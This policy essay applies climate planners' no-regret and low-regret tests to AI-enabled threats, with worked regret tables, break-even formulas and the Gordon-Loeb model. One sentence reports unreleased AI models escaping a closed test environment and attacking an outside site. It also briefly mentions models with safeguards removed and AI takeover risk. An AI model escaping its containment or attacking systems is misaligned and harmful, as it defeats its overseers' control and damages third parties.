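# No-regret and low-regret measures in preparing for AI-enabled threats

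## What a no-regret measure is and where the idea comes from

A no-regret measure is a precaution that is worth its full cost in every plausible future, including one in which the threat that prompted it never grows. For example, a hospital might keep a copy of its patient records on storage with no network connection, and test the copy twice a year by restoring it onto spare machines. The hospital would then still have its records if a fire destroyed the server room, or if a criminal gang or an AI system acting on its own encrypted the live system and demanded a ransom. Fires and ransom gangs already exist, so if they are likely and costly enough to justify the expense, the backup is worth buying whether or not AI-run attacks ever become common.

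A low-regret measure may not be worthwhile in every future, but its cost is small compared with its benefit if the threat grows. The same hospital might buy more respirators than an ordinary winter requires. They may expire unused, which wastes a little money, or they may keep the wards staffed through an epidemic.

The labels "no-regret" and "low-regret" now appear often in arguments about how to prepare for AI, because people disagree sharply about how fast AI will advance and how dangerous it will be. A measure worth having under any of their forecasts lets them act before they settle the disagreement. The labels are also easy to abuse, since someone who calls a proposal no-regret no longer has to defend a forecast.

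Computer scientists use "no-regret learning" to describe algorithms that make the same kind of choice repeatedly and whose average loss ends up no worse than that of the best single choice in hindsight. That property is unrelated to whether a precaution is worth taking.

### The threats

An AI-enabled threat is a harm that AI makes easier, faster, cheaper or larger, whether people direct the AI or it acts on its own. The trend is clearest for cyberattacks. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reported in August 2026 that the cyber capabilities of AI systems were doubling roughly every five months.

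Impersonation and fraud need less skill. The attacker uses AI to write or speak as someone the victim trusts, such as a manager, a bank or a relative, to obtain money or access. Most commercial models will refuse an openly criminal request, but users have trained other models not to. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (October 2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper said that anyone can find about 15,000 of these "uncensored" models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models. His examples were hate speech and instructions for crimes, but such models would presumably also write a fake letter from a bank.

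In a biological attack, AI would help someone make or alter a pathogen. According to the Institute for Progress, current models can design viral genomes that function, and they beat human virologists on questions about troubleshooting laboratory procedures. Whether this helps a novice build a weapon is disputed, and measurements up to mid-2025 showed no significant effect.

AI systems may also act outside human control, without an attacker directing them. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

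Nobody can say with confidence how large any AI-enabled threat will be in ten years. The terms "no-regret" and "low-regret" come from climate planners, who had already been dealing with that kind of uncertainty for some time.

### Origins in climate adaptation

Willows and Connell (2003), in *Climate adaptation*, a technical report for the UK Climate Impacts Programme (UKCIP), advised decision-makers to look for "no regret" options, which should bring benefits under any foreseeable climate, including today's. They cautioned that in many circumstances no such option will exist, and the choice will then depend partly on the decision-maker's attitude to risk. They recommended stating that attitude openly.

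The 2003 report distinguished three terms that people often confuse, and a later UKCIP guidance note, *Identifying adaptation options*, gives examples of each. No-regrets options are those whose social and economic benefits exceed their costs however much the climate changes. Low-regrets options cost relatively little and may bring large benefits, but mainly if the climate changes. An example is a new housing development with bigger drains than present rainfall requires. Win-win options reduce climate risk while serving another purpose, which is often the main reason for adopting them. A green roof, for example, slows rainwater runoff, cools the building and cuts its energy use.

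The standard example of a no-regret measure is repairing leaking water pipes. A water company pays to treat and pump every litre, including those that leak out. If a repair saves more in treatment and pumping than it costs to dig up the street, it is worth doing even if the climate never changes. If droughts become longer, the repair is worth even more, because it leaves more water for customers when water is scarce.

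However, leak repair is a no-regret measure only up to a point. The first repairs stop large leaks cheaply, but fixing the last small leak beneath a busy junction may cost more than the water is worth unless there is a severe drought. Whether a measure is no-regret therefore depends on its scale, location and price. "Fix the leaks" is too vague to be called no-regret, as are "back up your data" and "monitor for disease".

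If fixing the pipes pays today, why has the company not done it already? Sometimes the measure has been wrongly labelled no-regret because someone left out a cost. But UKCIP also listed tight budgets, a lack of in-house expertise and planning horizons too short to see the return as reasons why organisations pass up sensible measures. Overcoming these obstacles also takes money and effort, which should be counted when assessing a measure.

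UKCIP's own lists also show that the line between the terms can be blurred. They class avoiding flood plains when choosing a site as a no-regrets option and restricting development in flood-prone areas as a low-regrets one, though both keep buildings off land that may flood. A likely reason is that a firm choosing a site weighs its own costs, whereas a restriction imposes costs on landowners and builders who did not choose it.

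### One method among several

No-regret options were meant to be one method among several. In *Strategies to adapt to an uncertain climate change* (2008), the French economist Stéphane Hallegatte examined five methods for long-lived investments, the first of which was choosing no-regret strategies. The others were favouring reversible and flexible options, buying safety margins in new investments, relying on "soft" measures such as long-term planning, and shortening the time horizon of decisions, for instance by putting up buildings not expected to last a century.

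Hallegatte (2010) illustrated the underlying difficulty with a building. Designing one for the climate of Córdoba is no harder or more expensive than designing one for the climate of Paris. Designing one that suits both is harder and costs more, and climate models disagree about which present-day city a given place will resemble in 2070. An architect who relies on one model may therefore design the wrong building. A safety margin protects against this, but its extra cost is never recovered if the climate stays stable. A no-regret option, where one exists, avoids this problem.

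*Investment Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, a World Bank paper by Hallegatte, Shah and colleagues, concludes that no single method is best in general, and that the right one depends on a project's lifetime, cost and vulnerability. A measure against AI-enabled threats that fails the no-regret test may still be a good idea as a safety margin or a reversible step, but its advocates then have to argue for it on those grounds.

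The sources also differ on how much "every future" covers. Hallegatte (2010) described a no-regret strategy as one that brings benefits without climate change and in *most* climate scenarios. Lavell, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2012) set a stricter standard in *Climate Change*, the opening chapter of a report on extreme events by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. They required net benefits over the entire range of anticipated futures, so a net loss in one plausible scenario disqualifies a measure. Willows and Connell instead required that there be no apparent uncertainty about which option is *best*. A measure can be worth having in every future without being the best use of the money in any of them, and calculating its regret would show this.

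Lavell and colleagues treated no-regrets decisions as a special case of robustness. A robust plan performs well over a wide range of futures, even if it is not the ideal plan for any one of them. They noted that such a plan has a political advantage, because people may agree on it while disagreeing about what will happen and what they value. This is much of the attraction for AI policy, where an engineer who expects catastrophe and a minister who expects a productivity boom may both approve the same backup budget.

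The chapter also describes how the levees around New Orleans made a hazardous area safer, which led more people to live behind them. When the levees proved inadequate against Hurricane Katrina's surge, many more people were in its path. The geographer Gilbert White had warned as early as 1942 that levees give a false sense of security. A levee seems worth its cost in any year without a great storm, so an assessment based only on ordinary years would have favored building it and left out the added risk from people moving in behind it.

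### How the idea reached AI

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) brought the distinction between climate mitigation and climate adaptation to AI policy. Mitigation cuts emissions at the source, and adaptation adjusts society to whatever change comes anyway. Their counterpart to mitigation is capability-modifying interventions, which are decisions about which AI systems companies build, who may use them, and which requests the systems refuse. Adaptation to AI takes the capabilities and their spread as given and tries to reduce the resulting harm.

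Bernardi and colleagues gave two main reasons why society cannot rely on controlling the systems alone. First, as the cost of building a given capability falls, more organisations can build it, and supervising them all becomes impractical and, in their view, undesirable. The computing needed to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Second, safeguards are unreliable because some developers never install them, small teams can remove them cheaply, and models leak. Events since then have mostly supported this. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by about six months, and that he would expect one with the hacking ability of this year's strongest closed models by around Christmas.

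Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it in a way that could do harm, an initial harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Adaptation works on the last three. Their running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends a company's staff deceptive messages, each tailored to its recipient, to get at secret files. The company can make the attempt harder by keeping staff names and contact details out of easy reach (they call this avoidance). It can make the attempt less likely to succeed by training staff, flagging suspect messages and requiring a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files (defence). It can limit the damage from a theft by planting false documents among the real ones (remedy). The hospital's backup is also a remedy, because it limits the loss after attackers wreck the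 live system.

The framework sorts measures by where they act, not by whether they are worth their cost. Bernardi and colleagues explicitly made no claim about the merits of their example measures or the likelihood of the threats. For attacks on critical infrastructure, their examples range from spare capacity and rapid repair plans to international justice agreements, and it would be surprising if all of these were worth their cost if AI-enabled attacks stayed rare. Adaptation does come closer to no-regret in one respect, because it leaves useful applications of AI alone. Blocking an AI system's knowledge of virology also hampers students and scientists, whereas better defences against disease do not.

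The explicit low-regret claim came in August 2026, and its background was a quarrel about speed. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development, meaning AI systems that do AI research. The Institute for Progress assessed the letter. It found empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation, but much less understanding of how far this would speed up AI or what risks it would bring. It therefore looked for policies that would be defensible without an answer, and proposed that any such policy should:

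1. target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
2. slow the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely;
4. avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries;
5. avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

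The companion essay *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, presented the five criteria as a way to keep policy as targeted and "low-regret" as possible. The third criterion comes directly from UKCIP's definitions but is looser than either of them. Its "or" lets a measure pass on low cost or clear benefits alone, without comparing the two. The other criteria guard against particular harms, such as slower growth or a regulator that serves a few large firms. Writing these down is useful because a narrow budget comparison would miss them. These criteria also reflect value judgments, and someone who thinks AI is already spreading too fast would reject the second.

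The 23 recommendations cover transparency, government expertise, guidelines for managing risk, technology for verifying agreements, resilience, the American lead over China, and diplomacy. The resilience recommendations fit the no-regret label best. The Institute for Progress wants AI used to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software before attackers reach them. It also wants $80 million a year for a pathogen early-warning system that adds genetic sequencing to existing checks on travellers, wastewater and patients. Software flaws and natural outbreaks already do damage, so the case for these measures does not depend on a forecast about AI, though the size of the benefit still needs to be estimated.

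Recommendations 15 and 16 would tighten export controls on AI chips and the machines that make them. The argument is that the United States has about ten times China's computing power for AI and a lead of about eight months. Stricter controls, on this view, could raise that ratio to well over a hundred and extend the lead by several months, giving more time to prepare. Critics of such controls, including the chipmaker Nvidia, reply that they reduce American firms' sales and push China to build its own chip industry. If the feared risks never grow, those drawbacks remain, and the benefit left is a commercial and military advantage, which many Americans value but other countries have no reason to.

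The recommendations to build more power supply and data centres run into a similar difficulty. The Institute for Progress itself cites a Gallup poll in which a large majority of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, and people who see rapid AI development as the danger would expect the extra computing power to do the most harm in the futures they worry about. Chip controls and data centres may still be good policy, but the case for them depends on views about China and the pace of AI. A no-regret measure is meant to be one that people can adopt without agreeing on either.

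## How to test whether a measure qualifies

Testing a no-regret claim means listing the plausible futures and working out how the measure would do in each. *Adaptation in the UK* (Ranger, Millner and colleagues, 2010) gives climate planners a simple table for this, with a row for each option, a column for each future and the outcome in each cell. Applied to AI-enabled threats, the procedure takes six steps.

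1. Name the measure and the alternative. The measure has to be specific, such as "keep a weekly offline copy of the records and test it twice a year". The alternative is usually doing nothing, which in practice means carrying on with what the organisation already has. If a hospital already copies its records to a second server every night, only the extra protection from the offline copy counts.
2. List the futures. One of them must be a future in which AI changes little, because that is where a precaution against AI is most likely to waste money. Ranger and colleagues recommend including plausible best and worst cases, and describing each future precisely enough to say what every option would lead to. "AI becomes dangerous" fails that requirement. "Criminals use AI agents to encrypt a hospital's network within an hour of getting in" meets it.
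3. List all the costs, including those that never appear on an invoice.
4. Score the measure in each future. The score is its net benefit, meaning the losses it prevents, plus its side benefits, minus all its costs.
5. Compare the scores with those of other things that the same money, staff or attention could buy.
6. Write down what evidence would change the scores. The hospital might decide in advance to drop a detection tool that raises more than twenty false alarms for each real intrusion.

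The standard method assumes that the likelihood of each future does not depend on which option the planner picks. This holds for flood planning, since building a wall does not make the sea rise faster, but it may not hold for attackers, who can adapt. Once hospitals have good backups, for example, a criminal gang may threaten to publish patient records instead of encrypting them. One solution is to define each future by what attackers are able to do, then estimate how they would respond to each option. Their response then changes the options' scores but not the list of futures.

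If a measure is hard to undo, the table also needs a row for buying it later. Ranger and colleagues give the example of a sea wall that lasts 40 years. Its benefits are fairly certain for the first 20 years, but after that they depend on how far the sea rises. If planners will know that after 20 years, waiting may be better than building now, even if building now would be worth its cost on average. Waiting is most attractive when the uncertainty is large and will soon shrink, when an unneeded wall would waste a lot of money, and when the wall would do little good in the meantime. A ten-year contract for an AI detection tool may meet these conditions, since a year or two of experience should reveal much about how attackers use AI. Offline backups do not, because a fire or a ransom gang could destroy the records while the hospital waits.

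### The climate test and minimax regret

People use such tables for two different tests and often confuse them. The climate test is the rule behind the climate planners' definition, under which a no-regret measure has to beat doing nothing in every future. Write B(m, f) for the net benefit of measure m in future f, with doing nothing set at zero. Then:

*m passes the climate test if B(m, f) > 0 for every future f.*

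The other test comes from the American statistician Leonard Savage, who proposed it in the early 1950s. In his sense, the regret of an option in a given future is the gap between its net benefit and that of the best option available in the same future:

*R(m, f) = [highest net benefit of any option in f] − B(m, f).*

Savage's rule, minimax regret, is to find the largest regret that each option has in any future, and then to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest:

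*choose the m that minimises the maximum of R(m, f) over all futures f.*

Both tests work without probabilities, which is useful when people disagree about how likely a future is. Analysts willing to estimate probabilities can weight the scores by them instead, and also work out how likely a threat must be for a measure to break even.

Suppose a hospital can afford one of three equally priced measures: offline backups, a specialised tool for detecting AI-run intrusions, or a cyber awareness campaign for staff. The scores here are invented, and a unit might be $100,000 over five years.

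| Net benefit | A: AI changes little | B: AI speeds up ordinary crime | C: a destructive AI-run attack | Passes the climate test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline backups | +2 | +6 | +40 | Yes |
| Detection tool | −8 | +15 | +10 | No |
| Awareness campaign | +1 | +1 | +1 | Yes |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

The backups barely repay their cost in future A, where they help only after fires, equipment failures and the ransom attacks that already happen. In future C, they save the hospital. The detection tool is good at catching a larger number of ordinary criminals, but it wastes money if there are few of them and is of limited use against an attack that finishes before anyone reads the alert. The campaign does a little good in every future.

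A measure's regret in each future is the best score in that column minus the measure's own score. In future B, the best score is the detection tool's 15, so backups, with 6, have a regret of 9.

| Regret | A | B | C | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline backups | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Detection tool | 10 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Awareness campaign | 1 | 14 | 39 | 39 |
| Do nothing | 2 | 15 | 40 | 40 |

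The campaign passes the climate test because it is worth its cost in every future, but it is still the worst of the three purchases. The hospital can spend the money only once, and in future C choosing the campaign over backups leaves it 39 worse off. Only doing nothing has a larger regret. The backups are the best choice under Savage's rule, but they still have some regret in future B. An option has zero regret in every future only if it is always the best choice, and few measures are.

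If the hospital could afford two of the three measures, each row should be a pair of measures. A pair's score may be less than the sum of the two separate scores, because the backups don't need to repair a loss that the detection tool has prevented.

Savage's rule can also favour a measure that fails the climate test. In another example from Ranger and colleagues, a wall costs C and fully protects a town from a one-metre rise in sea level, which would otherwise cause a loss of L. The wall always fails the climate test, because the town loses C if the sea does not rise. Its largest regret is therefore C, while the largest regret of doing nothing is L − C, the amount that the wall would have saved. Under Savage's rule, the town builds the wall if L is more than twice C. If the wall costs $10 million, the town builds it to prevent a loss of $25 million but not one of $15 million. Under maximin,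 an older and more pessimistic rule, the town chooses the option with the least bad worst outcome, so it builds the wall in both cases.

Under minimax regret, an option nobody would choose can change the ranking of the others. Suppose a supplier offers the hospital a fraud-screening system that scores −30, +50 and −20 in the three futures. Its largest regret is 60, so it comes last. But it raises the best score in future B from 15 to 50, which increases the largest regret of the backups to 44 and that of the detection tool to 35. The tool now beats the backups, though neither has changed. The climate test avoids this because it compares each measure only with doing nothing. Anyone using minimax regret should therefore run it with and without the options that are not serious candidates.

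### Hidden costs

The scores are only as reliable as the list of costs behind them. Advocates of a measure most easily leave out these costs.

- Money and staff time: the purchase price does not include the hours that staff spend installing, testing and maintaining the measure. They would otherwise have spent those hours on something else.
- Lost availability: safeguards also stop legitimate work, as when a nurse cannot open a patient's record because a security check has failed.
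- New ways in for attackers: security software often has deep access to the systems it protects, and a backup server holds a copy of everything. An attacker who takes over either one gains a great deal.
- Dependence on a supplier: one supplier's mistake can reach all its customers at once. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, cites the case of CrowdStrike, a security company whose faulty update crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024.
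- Lost skills: people who let a tool do their checking get out of practice, and may be unable to take over when it fails.
- Lost liberty: monitoring and identity checks intrude on people who have done nothing wrong, even if nobody misuses the data. Function creep, the use of a system for purposes beyond its original one, adds to the cost later.
- Attackers moving to other targets: a well-defended hospital may only send the gang to the clinic down the road. The hospital's gain is then partly the clinic's loss.
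- False reassurance: people take more risks when they feel protected, as the families who moved in behind the New Orleans levees did. A hospital that has never tried to restore its backups may also put off other precautions because of them.

Many of these costs differ from one future to another, so subtracting the same total in every column is a mistake. A security tool with deep access to the network is a bigger liability in a future with more skilled attackers, and staff who can still work by hand are worth more in a future with longer outages.

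Lost liberty is especially hard to enter in the table because both tests use subtraction and so need a common unit. Ranger and colleagues describe two ways to handle values that have no market price. An assessor can estimate a price, or treat the value as a separate criterion and ask people how much they care about it. A separate column seems better for liberty, because a price would hide disagreement about what liberty is worth in a total that few people will check.

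### Which futures, and whose costs

Suppose an engineer at the hospital points out that intruders could secretly corrupt records for months, so that every backup is already spoiled when they attack. In this future, D, the backups score +2 because they would still be useful after a fire, while the detection tool scores +40 and the campaign +1. The largest regret is now 38 for the backups, 39 for the campaign and still 30 for the detection tool. Under Savage's rule, the best choice is the tool, the only one of the three that fails the climate test. Someone who considers future D too far-fetched to include would still prefer the backups.

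The result of the climate test also depends on which futures are listed. Adding a future can make a passing measure fail but can never make a failing one pass, so a short list makes it easier for any proposal to pass. For example, the detection tool passes if the hospital leaves out future A. This is why one future must be a world in which AI changes little. It also helps to agree on the futures before anyone has seen the scores, and to include some suggested by people who dislike the proposal.

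Whether a measure qualifies also depends on whose gains and losses are counted, and how heavily. Suppose a bank makes its customers confirm large transfers by video call. In every future, the bank gains 9 from reduced fraud, and the customers together lose 6 in wasted time and blocked payments. The measure passes with a total of +3. Ranger and colleagues describe a method called equity weighting, in which a loss counts for more if it falls on people with lower incomes. If the customers who lose are mostly poor and the assessor counts their losses double, the total becomes 9 − 12 = −3, and the measure fails in every future. If the bank counted only its own gain, it would call the measure no-regret in both cases.

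An organisation's security choices can also harm or benefit others. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, researchers used the term "security externality" for a vulnerability that one firm creates and others suffer from. As Jackson recounts, they also worried that firms would not invest in protection if they expected their partners not to, because trouble could still reach them through the partners' systems. A measure whose benefits depend on other firms might fail the climate test for one firm acting alone but pass if the whole industry adopts it. Assessors should therefore state whether a score applies to a firm, an industry or a country, and how many others they assume will take part.

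### Putting numbers on disasters that have not happened

Insurers usually estimate future losses from past claims. They have few claims to go on for large AI-caused losses, and according to EconoFact, many are not confident that they could cover such losses. EconoFact cites a 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had been unable to buy as much insurance against emerging AI risks as it might need. Anyone filling in the column for a destructive AI-run attack also has few past cases from which to estimate losses.

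One approach is to assess the measure under a few scenarios across the range and see how much the result changes. Brian Jackson of the American research institute RAND did this in his July 2026 paper. He argues that accidents involving AI will become a normal part of life, so countries and firms should aim for the largest benefit from AI after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. His four scenarios all assume that AI brings large benefits and differ only in the harm, which ranges from occasional small incidents to near-catastrophic damage. In the two middle scenarios, the harm is slightly less or slightly greater than the benefits.

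Jackson then imagines a country that adopts advanced AI later than the leader but is better prepared, with costs 5 percent lower. In the middle scenarios it eventually overtakes the leader. He calls the illustration notional, but some invented figures show why it works. If the benefits are 100 a year and the leader's costs are 98, the leader nets 2 a year, while the better-prepared country has costs of 93.1 and nets 6.9. If it starts five years late, it catches up about two years after starting. If the leader's costs are only 20, the leader nets 80 a year and the latecomer 81, so the latecomer needs 400 years to catch up. A small saving therefore matters a lot when costs nearly equal benefits, but very little when AI goes well.

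The same figures can go into the climate test. Suppose the preparations behind the 5 percent saving cost 2 a year.

| Scenario | Yearly cost of AI incidents | Saving of 5 percent | Net benefit of preparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large net benefit from AI | 20 | 1 | −1 |
| Small net benefit | 98 | 4.9 | +2.9 |
| Small net cost | 102 | 5.1 | +3.1 |
| Large net cost | 200 | 10 | +8 |

The preparations fail because of the mildest scenario, and they would do even worse in a future where AI changes little, which is not one of Jackson's four scenarios. They could still be no-regret if they had enough side benefits. Jackson expects many of them to, since stronger defences against disease help with natural outbreaks, and many of the precautions the United States took after September 11 proved useful against other dangers. But side benefits depend on the particular measure, so each one needs its own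 row. Jackson also leaves out how costs and benefits fall within a country, so even in his best scenario, some people could get the benefits while others bear the costs.

Another approach is to ask insurers to estimate the losses. *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, August 2026) proposes that the US government copy an exercise it already runs for terrorism. Congress created the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program in 2002, when insurers had no useful record of attacks on the scale of September 11. Every year the Treasury publishes a detailed imaginary attack and asks insurers what they would have to pay under their current policies. Participation has been mandatory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers, and at least 90 percent of the relevant companies respond. A third party combines the answers and removes the names.

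In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a fuel-laden cargo plane into data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, while a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), insurers expected to pay about $14.6 billion in total, nearly $13 billion of it for the cyber losses. The total for the 2025 scenario, an attack in Newark, was about $1.5 billion. Insurers can therefore estimate losses from an event that has never happened, though nobody can check whether the estimate is accurate.

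The obvious objection is that AI disasters are much harder to foresee than bombs, could be much larger, and might set off one another. Carpenter and his co-authors reply that the damage would often be familiar even if the cause is new, because insurers already think about epidemics and failures of cloud services. This is convincing for a measure such as offline backups, whose value depends on how much harm a hospital suffers when it loses its records, regardless of who or what destroyed them. It is less convincing for an AI takeover, which resembles nothing that insurers have priced.

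*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) deals with disasters that nobody has thought of yet. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined, and argues that regular scenario writing moves events out of the last group. It recommends that the scenario writers work independently of the underwriters, who would estimate the damage and probability of each scenario.

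The Treasury's loss questions cover the size of the damage but not its likelihood. This matters for another argument in the August proposal, that underwriting would calm excessive fears because insurers would give little weight to implausible catastrophes. If nobody asks insurers how likely a scenario is, they cannot do this, and the exercise would produce a series of large and frightening figures. The gap matters less for the climate test and minimax regret, which use the size of the losses in each future and ignore their likelihood.

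The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, objected in a comment to the Treasury (FDD 2026) that the terrorism programme was not designed for cyber risk, and that terrorism probably accounts for only a fraction of the cyber losses that companies want to insure. It called for a separate federal programme to share large cyber losses with insurers. The objection is a good reason not to extend the terrorism programme's payouts to AI, but it does little to weaken the August proposal, which would copy the programme's loss estimates.

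Insured losses are also only part of the total. The Treasury does not ask small insurers its scenario questions, and in every year but 2020 it has left out liability claims, which made up an estimated 12 percent of the losses from September 11. Insurers' answers omit victims without insurance, and deaths and suffering beyond what a policy pays for. A column filled in from these answers would therefore understate both the harm and the value of any measure that prevents it.

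Carpenter and his co-authors put the terrorism programme's cost at $4 million to $7 million a year, which would make an AI version a plausible low-regret measure. That figure appears to cover only government spending, and several hundred insurers would also have to pay staff to work out their answers. Insurers would estimate losses under present defences, so their answers would not directly show the value of a new measure. To value offline backups, the Treasury would have to ask about the same attack twice, once with hospitals as they are and once with tested offline copies of their records.

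## Counting the benefit against threats that exist without AI

Some measures repay their cost just by protecting against existing threats from criminals, accidents and natural diseases. This is the strongest argument for calling a measure no-regret, because it requires only records of how often these threats cause losses now, with no forecast about AI.

The argument covers only the future where AI changes little. To pass the climate test, a measure must also be worth its cost in the futures where AI changes a lot, and advocates often assume that it will be.

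### The break-even probability

A short calculation shows how likely a loss must be in a given year for a measure to pay for itself:

*break-even probability = yearly cost ÷ (loss × share of the loss that the measure prevents)*

Suppose an attack that shut down a hospital's records would cost it $4 million, and a measure would prevent half of that loss. If the measure costs $60,000 a year, the annual break-even probability is 60,000 ÷ 2,000,000, or 3 percent. If it costs $150,000, the probability is 7.5 percent. If 5 percent of similar hospitals suffer such an attack each year, the measure saves an average of $100,000 a year. It is therefore worth buying now at $60,000, but at $150,000 it loses money unless AI or something else raises the attack rate by more than half.

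A measure's cost should include hidden costs such as staff time, and side benefits should be subtracted from it. If the $150,000 measure also saved $70,000 a year in routine work, its net cost would be $80,000 and its break-even probability would be 4 percent, so the hospital should buy it today.

The share of the loss that a measure prevents matters as much as the probability of attack. If the $60,000 measure prevents only a quarter of the loss, its break-even probability doubles to 6 percent and it is no longer worth its cost. A supplier's optimistic claim about its product can therefore mislead a buyer as badly as a wrong forecast about AI.

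The probability and the loss must also describe the same kind of event. A UK government press release put the average cost of a significant cyber incident at £195,000 and reported that half of small businesses had suffered a breach or attack in the previous 12 months. Multiplying the two would give the average small business an expected loss of almost £100,000 a year, which is far too high because the "half" includes many businesses whose breaches or attacks did little damage.

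The formula is also based only on average losses. A clinic that would go bankrupt after a $4 million loss has good reason to pay more for a protective measure than the measure saves on average, just as people pay more for fire insurance than they expect to claim.

### How much to spend on security

The break-even formula judges one measure at one price, but an organisation also has to decide how much to spend on security overall. The best-known answer comes from a model that Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published in 2002. As Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, restate it, the model has three fixed quantities: the probability *p* of an attack, the probability *v* that an attack succeeds, and the loss *ℓ* if it does. Spending an amount *z* lowers the probability of success from *v* to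 *S(z, v)*. The organisation should choose the *z* that maximises:

*net benefit = (v − S(z, v)) × p × ℓ − z*

The model assumes that each extra dollar of spending reduces the risk by less than the one before. The organisation should keep spending until the next dollar saves only a dollar.

For example, suppose a hospital has a 25 percent chance of a serious attack each year, a 20 percent chance that the attack succeeds, and a loss of $4 million if it does. Its expected loss is $200,000 a year. Suppose also that the first $20,000 of spending halves the risk and that the effect of further spending follows one of the two types of curve that Gordon and Loeb studied.

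| Yearly spending | Remaining expected loss | Spending plus loss |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| $20,000 | $100,000 | $120,000 |
| $40,000 | $66,700 | $106,700 |
| $60,000 | $50,000 | $110,000 |
| $80,000 | $40,000 | $120,000 |

The total is lowest when the hospital spends about $43,000, or 22 percent of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb showed that, for both types of curve, the best amount never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss. The best amount is often below that limit.

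A measure can pass the break-even test and still cost too much. If the hospital spent $90,000 to halve its expected loss, it would come out $10,000 ahead. But its spending ceiling is about $74,000, so if the model is right, it would do better to spend less.

The model also implies that a firm may do better to spend more on protecting a moderately vulnerable set of data than a highly vulnerable one, according to *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a practical guide to the model. If AI lets attackers break into an ageing system almost at will, the hospital might do better to replace the system than to keep adding protection.

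The ceiling depends on how quickly the returns to spending fall. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed a curve that meets all the original conditions but makes it worth spending almost 50 percent of the expected loss. When he relaxed one technical condition, the figure came close to 100 percent. On his curves, spending can remove nearly all the risk with slowly falling returns. Some real defences may fit the model even less well. If an attacker needs only one way in, securing nine of a network's ten entrances may achieve little until the tenth is secure too. *Investing in Cybersecurity* reports that mathematicians have since extended the 37 percent result to many other curves, but nobody can be sure that a particular hospital's defences follow one of them.

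Like the flood planners' method, the model assumes that the threat does not react to the defence. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who weighs costs against gains. This generally raises the best level of spending on defence, which for some systems approaches the entire potential loss.

The original model describes a single decision, but threats and defences change over time. Callegaro and colleagues model attacks that come in bursts, as they do after someone discovers a software flaw, and defences that lose value as technology ages. In their simulations, a budget that responds to attacks does better than a fixed one. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021) finds that the prospect of a technological shift can lower the best level of spending, presumably because today's purchases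 may soon be obsolete.

It is therefore reasonable to use the 37 percent rule to question a security budget that approaches the whole expected loss from ordinary crime, but the rule is a poor reason to reject a measure against attackers who adapt quickly, as people fear attackers using AI will.

### Evidence from insurance claims

The formulas require a figure for how much loss a measure prevents, and good figures are scarce. Some of the best-known evidence comes from Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme that certifies organisations for having five basic technical controls, including up-to-date software and limits on access to accounts and data.

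The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), carried out by the consultancy Pye Tait, cites 2022 insurance data in which certified organisations made 80 percent fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. In an October 2024 speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the UK minister Feryal Clark gave a newer figure of 92 percent and said that the government could now "prove" that the scheme improves security.

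The insurance data do not prove that the controls caused the whole difference in claims, because organisations that seek certification may already be more careful. Suppose uncertified organisations make 10 claims per 1,000 policies and certified ones make 2, which is 80 percent fewer. If the certified organisations would have made 5 claims without the controls, the controls prevented 3 of those 5, or 60 percent.

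The evaluation contains signs of this problem. Certified organisations rated their concern about cyberattacks at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 among those that had never held a certificate. The certified organisations also thought they would very likely have adopted the controls without the scheme. If they are right, the controls may work well while the certificate adds little. DSIT warns that they may be overconfident about what they would have done.

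About 35 percent of certified organisations said they first joined mainly because government contracts required it. Comparing their claims with those of similar uncertified firms may give a fairer estimate, because caution was not their main reason for joining. Claim counts would still not show how large the losses were, and a few very large losses could matter more than many small ones.

DSIT also cites a 2015 technical study in which 99 percent of the internet-based vulnerabilities tested were dealt with when the controls were in place, compared with none without them. This is a plausible reason for the lower number of claims, although closing a vulnerability does not necessarily prevent a loss.

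The evidence suggests that basic controls reduce losses, but by an uncertain amount. That may be enough to justify a cheap measure, though an expensive one would need much better evidence. If the controls cost a firm £1,000 a year and prevented 80 percent of a £195,000 loss, they would break even if the yearly chance of such a loss were about 0.6 percent. If they prevented only 40 percent, the break-even chance would be about 1.3 percent. A firm that put its yearly chance at 3 percent could reasonably buy them in either case.

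### Why measures that pay are not already in place

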